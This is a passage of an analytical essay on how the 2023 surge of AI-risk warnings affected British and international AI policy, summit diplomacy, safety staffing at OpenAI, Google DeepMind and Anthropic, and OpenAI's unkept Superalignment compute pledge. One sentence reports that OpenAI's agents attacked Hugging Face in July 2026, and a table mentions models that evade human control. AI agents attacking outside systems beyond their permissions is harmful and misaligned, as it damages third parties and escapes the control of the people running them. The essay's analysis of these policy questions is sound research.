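Sunak also pushed for strong language. Fortune (2023) reported two weeks before the summit that he wanted governments to recognise AI's potential to cause "catastrophic harm". A draft of the summit text placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers of dangerous frontier models. The White House was less interested in doomsday scenarios, according to ITPro Today. The final declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and this wording plausibly came from the host.

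### Crisis, institutions and the limits of the change

Sarah Cheung's 2025 study makes the most direct scholarly case that the surge influenced Britain's AI policy. It found that a sense of crisis changed the country's approach to AI. Cheung's method emphasises the role of ideas in policy, so she examines how people described AI as well as what each group wanted.

The dates support her account, since the same government described the problem differently in March and in June and changed its taskforce at about the same time as the description. But looking for the influence of ideas is better at showing that a description changed than at showing that the change drove the policy. A prime minister who wanted a summit for other reasons would also have started to talk about a crisis. A study of one country also can't show what a similar government would have done without that description.

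Cheung treats the release of generative models and the fear of existential threats as parts of one crisis, so her conclusion applies to the surge as a whole, and we can't use it to credit either the warnings or ChatGPT alone. She has no obvious wish to flatter the people who issued the warnings, though critics of a warning can also overrate its influence. In *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung 2024), an essay from the year before, she calls the extinction threats "purported" and argues that more mundane effects on shared social life deserve attention.

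In *Between Regulation and Promotion*, Busch compares Germany with Britain and argues that policy on generative AI depended less on rational choices between promotion and regulation than on past experience of regulating and each country's political system. He also thinks a feeling of enormous time pressure contributed considerably.

Busch and Cheung can both be right. People in Britain and Germany had used ChatGPT and read the same warnings, so that exposure can't explain why only Britain hosted a summit. The British prime minister had a parliamentary majority and could announce a summit and redirect a taskforce without passing a law, while the German chancellor led a three-party coalition, was already bound by EU negotiations, and had less freedom to act. But the time pressure Busch describes came largely from the surge.

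Chatham House researchers reached a similar view from case studies of other crises. They found that whether an incident leads to effective governance depends partly on how it is framed, but also on how concentrated authority is, whether institutions for coordination exist, and what incentives the main participants have. Sunak had the authority, and the AI companies had an incentive to cooperate because he was not proposing to regulate them.

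The 2023 surge of concern about AI risk changed Britain's diplomacy and its spending on safety research, but it changed British law very little. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that AI companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In February 2024, his government accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but it still proposed none.

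### New names for existing bodies

A burst of attention often leads an existing organisation to take up the new subject. This is quicker than creating a new one, because the staff, budget and legal powers are already in place. It also makes counts of new initiatives unreliable.

A count of AI initiatives based on press releases could include the British taskforce four times under different names. The government launched it with £100 million in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, gave it a stronger focus on safety under Hogarth in June, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

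The taskforce's change of emphasis matters more than its names. The New Statesman pointed out that the original announcement in April had stressed "sovereign" British capabilities and economic growth, while by June Sunak was presenting the taskforce as "cutting-edge safety research". Safety was already one of the aims in April, when the announcement also promised safe and reliable models. The change is still better evidence of the surge's effect than the taskforce's creation, because we know what the same £100 million was for beforehand.

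Counting can also hide real changes. The OECD's principles count as a 2019 initiative, even though the OECD revised them in May 2024, partly to deal with generative AI. The Global Partnership on AI would count as a new body in 2020 and drop out in 2024, when its members merged it with the OECD's work. The three initiatives that Ulnicane identifies as the first on generative AI all came from the G7, the OECD or the British government, none of which was new. The surge will seem to have had almost no international effect if a researcher counts only new organisations, and an enormous one if they count every announcement. A better record would compare each organisation's budget and work plan before and after November 2022.

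### The summits after Bletchley

The Bletchley summit produced few firm obligations. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that Sunak announced, with few details, that AI companies would give governments early access to their models. But two of the summit's decisions lasted. Governments agreed to keep meeting, and they commissioned a scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, on the risks of advanced AI.

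The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. Its declaration put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. China didn't sign it, but companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI promised to publish safety frameworks for their most powerful models. In February 2025 the French government called its meeting in Paris an "action" summit. China signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States refused. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's refusal as part of a turn away from safety, towards the priorities of the new American administration. In February 2026, India's summit in New Delhi focused on "impact" and on who can benefit from AI, according to Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026).

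The change of emphasis weakens the claim that the surge permanently put catastrophic risk at the top of the international agenda. It doesn't weaken the claim that the surge caused the Bletchley summit, because a real effect can be brief. Much of the claim about the summit series also still holds, since without Bletchley there would probably have been no New Delhi summit under that name in that year.

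The summits' agenda was also likely to broaden somewhat once the participants decided to rotate the host, because every host has its own interests. At Bletchley they chose South Korea and France as the next hosts. France wanted to promote its AI industry, consistent with its behaviour over the AI Act, and India, a later host, had little reason to hold a meeting mainly about a few American companies' models.

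In Britain, the emphasis changed with the government. Labour won the July 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. By September, AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024) asked whether Britain had moved from leading on safety to adopting AI at home. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on those models. This suggests that the 2023 shift toward safety depended heavily on Sunak and his view of AI that spring.

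The scientific report has kept to its original subject more closely than the summits have. Bengio's team published an interim version for Seoul, a full report in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and a second edition in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. All three cover the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Paris and New Delhi summits focused on other subjects.

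## Safety teams at AI companies

The public evidence doesn't show that AI companies' safety teams grew much faster after 2023 than before. Google DeepMind's main team on severe risks did grow faster, but the faster growth probably added fewer than a dozen people. OpenAI seems to have had about as many people working on such risks in early 2024 as in 2022, and then lost nearly half of them. No company seems to have published yearly headcounts using a consistent definition of safety work, so the evidence consists of outside estimates, a few growth rates and the recollections of former staff.

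### What existed before ChatGPT

OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, both had safety researchers by about 2016. In 2017, researchers from the two companies published a method for training a program by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT, so safety research both contributed to the 2023 surge of concern and responded to it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to put more emphasis on safety.

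DeepMind was also hiring before the surge. In May 2022 it advertised for scientists and engineers to join its two alignment teams, and people could apply if they were able to start within a year. Some people who joined in 2023 may therefore have received their offers before ChatGPT came out.

### Who counts as safety staff

"Safety" covers at least four kinds of work at an AI company. Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers intend. Other staff try to prevent people from misusing models, for example to get help building weapons. Content policy staff decide what a chatbot may say about subjects such as suicide or race. Security staff protect the models from theft and try to keep AI agents inside the systems they are supposed to use.

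Suppose a company has 20 alignment researchers and 80 content policy staff in 2022, and two years later has 25 alignment researchers and 275 content policy staff. It can truthfully say that its safety staff tripled, although it added only five alignment researchers. Companies do distinguish between alignment and other safety work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team for controlling AI much smarter than people, described the team's work as additional to existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models.

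In August 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's team on severe risks said the team's size could defensibly be put anywhere between 30 and 50 people. Even the higher figure did not include people working on the safety of current models.

The boundaries of safety teams also change over time. According to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), that team did much of the work on Google's policy for dangerous AI capabilities in 2024, but the work has since spread to a huge number of teams across Google. Counting only the original team would miss this expansion, while counting everyone involved would show a large rise, even if many of them have other jobs and spend only a few hours a month on safety.

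### Headcounts before and after 2023

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese 2022), first published two months before ChatGPT's release, is the best estimate from before then. It lists organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI and estimates how many full-time researchers each had, using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and information from people who worked there. A repeat count in September 2025 used similar methods. The table compares the two counts for technical researchers and adds figures from people inside the companies.

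| Company | September 2022 (95% range) | 2024, from insiders | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 to 50 in August | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | about 30, falling to 16 by August | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | – | 40 |

On these figures, the three companies' combined total grew from 55 researchers to 85 in three years, about 16 percent a year. But the 2025 figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic are probably too low. Readers of the count said so at the time, and one thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

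For the field as a whole, McAleese estimated that there were 277 technical researchers in 2022, and the 2025 count was about 600. The number grew by about 29 percent a year, almost the same as the 28 percent he estimated for the period before 2022. If both rates are right, the surge had no visible effect on the number of technical researchers.

Neither rate is reliable enough to show that. McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for 2022, so growth to 600 could have been anywhere from 2 to 82 percent a year. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because he got the bottom of the range by adding up the lowest figures for every organisation and the top by adding up the highest, and he is unlikely to have been too high or too low about all of them.

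The earlier growth rate results mostly from McAleese's assumptions. He had no headcounts for past years, so he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero at its founding to its 2022 size. The 2025 count instead used each organisation's current size for every year it had existed. This gave an estimate of more than 100 researchers for 2016, compared with fewer than 50 in the earlier model, although the evidence about 2016 had hardly changed. An estimate by Benjamin Todd, which McAleese cites, provides a partial check. Todd estimated that the field grew from about 30 people in 2017 to 100 in 2022, which is also 27 percent a year, although his total for 2022 is little more than a third of McAleese's.

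The evidence from Google DeepMind is better because the figures come from the safety team itself. The team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent between January and August 2024. If it had 40 people by then, it had about 21 at the end of 2022, which is close to McAleese's estimate. Had it grown by 28 percent a year, it would have had 27 people at the end of 2023 and 31 or 32 in August 2024, rather than about 29 and 40.

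So the team had perhaps eight or nine more people than if the earlier trend had continued, and most of the excess came in 2024. Some new members may have transferred from elsewhere in Google, which merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023.

The figures for OpenAI look quite different. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there until he resigned in April 2024. He said about 30 people had been working on the safety of general AI and only about 16 were left by August. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, but Goldman names eleven people who had left, including him, so most of the fall is easy to confirm.

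His starting figure may include governance staff as well as technical researchers. McAleese's 2022 estimate for OpenAI was also 30, made up of 20 technical and 10 non-technical researchers. If both men counted the same kinds of people, OpenAI's safety staff did not grow during the surge.

Growth is much easier to see outside the companies. Of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, about 240 were at organisations founded since the start of 2023, including about 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The case that the surge expanded AI safety research is stronger for government institutes and non-profits than for the companies.

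### Safety staff as a share of the company

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025. If its technical safety staff had also grown tenfold, from 20 in 2022, it would have had 200 safety researchers by 2025, but the count was 15. The dates don't match exactly, since OpenAI had already grown by September 2022. But even if it had 600 employees by then, it would have needed 100 safety researchers in 2025 to keep their share of staff the same. For that share to have held, the 2025 count would have to be too low by a factor of more than six, although including staff who work on the safety of current products could make up the difference.

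Anthropic and Google DeepMind both more than tripled in size over roughly the same period. Google DeepMind's growth includes the merger with Google Brain, which added many employees who didn't work on safety, so a fall in the safety team's share of staff there would not mean much. Anthropic's safety researchers increased from 15 to 40 by the two counts, somewhat more slowly than the company grew. McAleese had low confidence in the 15, and safety researchers are unusually hard to distinguish from other staff at a company whose founders describe safety as its purpose.

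The fall in the share of OpenAI's staff working on safety doesn't prove that the surge had no effect on safety hiring. ChatGPT's popularity made OpenAI far richer, so it could have hired more safety researchers while hiring salespeople and engineers even faster. The share is better evidence about priorities, because it would probably have risen if the warnings of 2023 had convinced OpenAI's leaders that safety deserved a larger part of the company's effort.

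### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement. The company wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

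AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that, according to Leike, most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. The new team's main plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research. That had already been one of three parts of the old team's programme, which OpenAI published in August 2022. The idea and most of the original staff therefore came from before the surge. The surge could more plausibly have led OpenAI to set a deadline, advertise for recruits and publicly promise so much computing power.

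OpenAI apparently did not keep the promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received close to 20 percent. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The two reports may rely on some of the same people. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

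The gap between the promise and what the team got is hard to measure, because OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, excluding any it added later. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5 percent of the July 2023 total each year. If OpenAI had since doubled its computing power, the same amount would have been only 2.5 percent of the new total. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure, and that it could even have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

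On that last reading, the reported 1 to 2 percent would have been on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before the fourth year. OpenAI could also point out that it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. No public evidence shows that other teams' work made up the difference, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

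Five of the sources said that the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never went back to work at the company, and without him the team had nobody senior enough to win arguments over chips. That would make the failure mostly a result of the board crisis. But another source said that the team had been short of chips from the start, which would suggest that the promise never had much effect on how OpenAI allocated them.

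Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them separate.

The safety programme that OpenAI announced in 2023 was mostly an existing team with a new name. OpenAI didn't give the team the resources it had promised, and closed it within a year. A list of measures announced in 2023 would therefore wrongly credit the surge with a large new safety programme. Counting safety teams would exaggerate the effect of the closure, because OpenAI reassigned researchers, but later resignations did reduce their number.

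### Why companies hired

After ChatGPT's release, rising revenue gave the leading companies more money for every kind of work. Their customers also wanted chatbots that did not insult people or leak private data. That demand explains hiring in content policy and misuse prevention better than it explains the growth of Google DeepMind's team in 2023 and 2024, because that team left most work on current models to others.

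Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to avoid the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's main model, because it thought they were poor guides to future risks. The team now works closely with the Gemini staff because, they say, today's models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, and that speed-up may start soon. These reasons concern severe risk, but the work also helps the product, so it has become harder to tell whether a company is funding a new post for safety or for the product.

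Safety work at AI companies also stems from the staff's own concern about AI risk, which predates 2023. In 2022, one of DeepMind's alignment teams already required an explanation of how each new project would reduce existential risk. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) still look for people who believe that general AI may come soon and may threaten humanity. They say many former members now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo told Goldman that, as of 2022, there was a plan at OpenAI and across the industry to test for long-term risks, agree voluntary commitments and use the results as a template for legislation.

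These beliefs explain why the teams existed when ChatGPT came out, and probably why the teams would have kept growing without it. The beliefs can't explain an acceleration in 2023 unless they spread to more people or to managers with bigger budgets. They can also shrink a team by leading people to quit. Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left OpenAI shared his view that general AI was fairly close and the company wasn't ready for it.

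Legal duties came too late to explain much of the early safety hiring. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September. Companies may have hired in anticipation of such laws, and they also needed staff to run tests and write policies under the voluntary commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. Legal duties are a much better explanation for safety work that spread across a whole company in 2025 and 2026.

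The publicity of 2023 may have affected the supply of recruits more than the demand for them. In July 2023, OpenAI appealed to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them that this was their "time to make the switch". If many did so because of ChatGPT or the warnings, companies could have filled posts they had struggled to fill. Monthly application figures from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would show whether interest jumped after the release, after the warnings, or not at all. No company has published such figures, so we know only that the companies wanted newcomers.

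The incidents of 2026 make comparisons of safety staffing that run to the end of the year less useful for judging the effect of the 2023 surge. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, every leading company had a new reason to put people on security and on containing its agents. If a company moved fifty engineers from products to security in August, its safety staff would rise by fifty without any hiring, and a researcher comparing 2022 with the end of 2026 could easily attribute the rise to the 2023 surge. It would be safer to end the comparison in June 2026 and count security staff separately throughout.

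## Separating the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings

Officials who wrote AI policy in the autumn of 2023 had seen both the technology and the warnings about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT only sixteen weeks before the pause letter and six months before the extinction statement. ChatGPT also helped cause the warnings. On 18 February 2023, before GPT-4 or the letter came out, the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an opinion piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Its argument, as Bruinsma and colleagues summarise it, was that techniques like ChatGPT were only a small step from general AI.

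Many readers came across ChatGPT and the warnings together. In *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, Pedersen (2024) examined 55 articles on ChatGPT from *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* that also touched on education, and found a theme of vulnerability, fear and existential risk in 19 of them. The theme is broader than extinction, but someone who only wanted to know about student essays had a fair chance of reading a warning too.

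### Direct and mediated effects

Suppose a minister tries ChatGPT and then proposes that companies label its output. The proposal is a direct effect of ChatGPT, because the warnings played no part in it. Now suppose ChatGPT alarms a scientist, whose public warning persuades the minister to require safety tests. The tests are an effect of the warning and also a mediated effect of ChatGPT, because ChatGPT prompted the warning. A study of campaigners and a study of ChatGPT could both correctly count the tests, so adding their totals would count the tests twice.

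The sizes of the direct and mediated effects depend on whether we add ChatGPT or the warnings first. In the invented example that gave the warnings 0.15 and ChatGPT 0.35, suppose nobody would have warned without ChatGPT, so that its total effect was 0.5. If we add ChatGPT first, its direct effect is 0.4 and the effect mediated by the warnings is 0.1. If we imagine the warnings appearing first, the direct effect is 0.3 and the mediated effect is 0.2. The warnings have a smaller effect when they come second because ChatGPT has already persuaded most of the people they could have persuaded.

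We estimate the total effect by imagining a world without ChatGPT, which means changing one company's decision and letting the consequences follow. To estimate the direct effect, we have to imagine that GPT-4 still came out but that hundreds of people didn't give the warnings it would normally have prompted.

Suppose that ministers who used ChatGPT a lot were more likely both to read the warnings and to want regulation. Ministers who read the warnings would then be keener on regulation than ministers who didn't, even if the warnings had no effect. Giving ChatGPT to randomly chosen ministers would not solve this problem, because they would still decide for themselves whether to read the warnings. Nobody ran experiments like this in 2023, so we have to rely on rougher evidence about when governments acted, where they acted and which harms they chose to address.

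### Before the best-known warnings

In the sixteen weeks between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, any effect on AI policy came largely from the shock of ChatGPT's capabilities. Politicians had plenty of chances to hear about the technology. JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's research service on 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI, found a peak in coverage in January 2023.

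Some governments acted almost at once. In January, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, mainly because of cheating. That month, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold introduced a bill he had drafted with the help of ChatGPT. It would have required companies with large generative models to register with the state's attorney general, assess risks and watermark text to prevent plagiarism. The European Parliament's lead negotiators were already drafting rules for general-purpose AI.

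So the shock of ChatGPT's capabilities could lead to proposals for binding rules on the models themselves without an open letter. But no government announced a safety institute, a summit on extreme risks or a compute threshold in those weeks, and the British government was about to say in a white paper that rules for foundation models were premature.

Sixteen weeks is a short time for a government to act, though. If ChatGPT alone would have led some government to announce a safety institute within a year, with the announcement equally likely in any week, there would still be a 69 percent chance of no announcement by the sixteenth week. If we began 50 percent confident that ChatGPT alone was enough, the lack of an announcement by late March should reduce our confidence only to about 41 percent. GPT-4 had also been out for just eight days when the letter appeared, so most of its effect came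 later, mixed with the effect of the warnings.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority took the most drastic early action against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. The authority opened an inquiry after reading press reports of the bug, according to its later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

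On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order gave several grounds. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records.

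The pause letter is unlikely to have caused the order, although it came out eight days earlier. The authority had already acted against another chatbot, Replika, in early February, partly because of the danger to children. On 4 April 2023 it sent OpenAI questions about how ChatGPT worked, what users were told, how OpenAI kept children out, and the leak. A week later it set nine conditions for lifting the order, including a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the conditions concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and Italians got ChatGPT back.

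A data protection authority can only cite data protection law, so its stated grounds would have been much the same even if fear of human extinction had motivated its president. The warnings might also have made an urgent order seem more reasonable than an ordinary letter, although the authority's earlier action against Replika suggests it was willing to issue such orders anyway.

Other EU countries had the same data protection law, the same chatbot and the same news, but none of them blocked ChatGPT. So even in this case, the shock of ChatGPT's capabilities led to a ban only because the regulator was unusually assertive. A court in Rome annulled the regulator's later €15 million fine in March 2026 on the ground that responsibility had passed to the Irish regulator, according to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy*.

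### China's rules for generative AI

China issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The rules included a requirement that companies label synthetic content that might mislead people. On 11 April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Under the draft, AI-generated content had to be accurate and reflect "core socialist values", and companies had to pass a security assessment before offering a product to the public.

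China's draft appeared less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Chinese companies were rushing to release their own chatbots, which gave the regulator an obvious reason to act, and it could build on the deepfake rules. Western campaigners had little access to Chinese officials, and the draft was mostly about controlling what chatbots told people.

The final version, published in July, was more lenient. It exempted products that companies did not offer to the public in China, and it asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy instead of requiring accuracy. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement both came between the two versions. If Western warnings had driven the rules, we would expect the text to become stricter during those months. The government more likely relaxed the rules because it wanted Chinese companies to catch up with OpenAI, much as France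 later wanted to protect Mistral.

China shows that a government could regulate generative AI quickly with little or no influence from Western advocacy. But its response is weak evidence of what the EU or the US would have done without the warnings, because the Chinese government already controlled online speech and could issue rules without a parliamentary vote. China also had some exposure to the warnings, since several Chinese scientists signed the extinction statement.

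### Harms that users could see

Anyone who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could notice false answers, and teachers could notice cheating. But officials who wrote rules about AI systems helping to start a pandemic or escaping human control must have learned of those dangers from somebody, because nobody could observe them directly. The table sorts some measures from 2023 and 2024 by whether people could observe the problems they address.

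| Measure | Main harms it addresses | Could ordinary users see them in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | Leaked or false personal data; access by children | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | False or forbidden content | Yes |
| Labelling provisions in Biden's order | Fake images, audio and text | Yes |
| Copyright duties in the AI Act | Training on authors' work without permission | Partly, when a model imitated an artist |
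| Reporting duties in Biden's order | Weapons, hacking, models that evade human control | No |
| Systemic-risk level in the AI Act | Large accidents, weapons, loss of control | Mostly no |
| Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Mostly no |

Warnings of some kind probably influenced the last three measures, but the warnings may not have been the public ones of 2023. The reporting duties came from people who had worried about powerful AI for years. AI safety discourse is also much older than the pause letter. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* describes that discourse as an influence on the Act's treatment of systemic risk, and notes that the code of practice has a whole chapter on safety and security.

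Developers can also discover dangers that users never see. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a report on its safety tests, in which outside experts had checked whether the model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. An official who read the report could have decided to regulate such risks without hearing from any campaigner. That decision would be hard to classify as an effect of the technology or of a warning, because the warning came from the company that made the technology.

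A minister frightened by talk of extinction may still propose labels for fake images, because labels are easy to explain and a proposal already exists. The content of a rule is therefore better evidence of where its text came from than of why a politician wanted to act.

### What changed in newspapers and official documents

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although they describe the increase as tenfold in the abstract.

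Software then searched the sentences that mentioned AI for language about danger, such as words for warnings, risks and crime. The share of articles with at least one such passage rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because coverage also grew, the number of articles linking AI with danger rose about 7.6-fold. It would have risen about 6.4-fold even if the share had stayed the same, so most of the increase came from newspapers writing much more about AI, and only a little from a change of tone. Articles in the later period also mentioned AI more often, which gave each one more chances to include a passage about danger.

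Two researchers also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the rise came from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud and abuse, which fits the capability shock. The share about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, which fits the warnings better.

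The later period ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes the pause letter and Hinton's resignation as well as ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. They report the results on danger only for the two half-years. Monthly figures would show how much of the rise had happened by mid-March.

The Swedish evidence suggests that warnings about extinction were a small part of the debate. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Of these, 31 mainly argued about concrete, near-term risks, 11 about hypothetical or existential ones, and 32 about something other than risk. The number of pieces on near-term risks rose much more after January 2023 than the number on long-term ones. No politician wrote any of the 11 pieces on hypothetical or existential risks. One mathematician wrote four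 of them, so the count depends heavily on one person.

For the EU, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) used software and close reading in *Post-GPT Policy* to study how policy documents and media articles discussed risk. They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education about AI, and large-scale risks. Only the last looks much like talk of catastrophe, and it could equally refer to false information reaching millions of people. The study also uses ChatGPT's release and the AI Act as its reference points rather than the warnings, so it can't show how much the warnings added to ChatGPT's effect.

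Policy can also change while the language used to discuss it stays the same. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research institute CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. They found that the stories about AI in the Parliament's documents changed little between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. In the same period, the Parliament went from discussing a law without special rules for foundation models to demanding detailed duties for their developers, evidently without needing a new story about AI to justify them.

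### What polls and experiments add

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether they feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and was 50 percent in June 2025.

These polls are more useful than the survey of local officials in one respect, because they include two readings from before most people had used ChatGPT. Concern barely rose between those readings, so an earlier trend can't explain the jump. But Pew didn't ask again until August, after eight months of ChatGPT and four months of prominent warnings. A poll in mid-March, before the warnings, would have been far more informative.

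Experiments can isolate the effect of the warnings, because all participants live in a world with ChatGPT but only some are shown extra warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or read nothing. They then judged what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

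The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

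In the second experiment, however, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Adjusted for the large number of comparisons, the chance of a result this strong would be about 5 percent if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily have produced. The repeat suggests that the earlier result was due to chance, though it doesn't rule out a small distraction effect.

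These experiments measure how five more headlines affected people, many of whom must have already seen similar ones in 2023. The first warning from a famous scientist may have had a much larger effect than later ones. The participants were also members of the public, and it is easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for a ministry to draft two laws.

Even advocates doubt how well talk of extinction works on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public mobilisation. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the 2023 warnings probably influenced policy more by persuading a few powerful people, such as Rishi Sunak, than by alarming voters.

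### The claim that the warnings were a distraction

Some critics accept that the warnings affected policy but think they made it worse. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Before the surge, in August 2022, *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already reported experts' concern that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

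Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out as two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future;
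- it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues find both largely unsupported. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in that finding.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than the warnings, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the money then led to more worry about risk. That seems right for most of the increase, since investors could see how many people were using ChatGPT. But the warnings may also have contributed, because an investor may find a technology more attractive if experts say it could transform the world.

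They reply that business leaders were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed existential risk from AI, and that many signatories of the extinction statement had no company to protect. They add that industries such as tobacco usually play down the dangers of their products. That comparison helps the critics as much as it hurts them, because it leaves open why AI executives did the opposite. The executives may have been sincerely concerned, or they may have expected strict licensing to keep out smaller rivals, as some Europeans suspected at the time. Either way, Sam Altman's request for government licences in May 2023 doesn't fit the claim that executives only wanted to regulate themselves.

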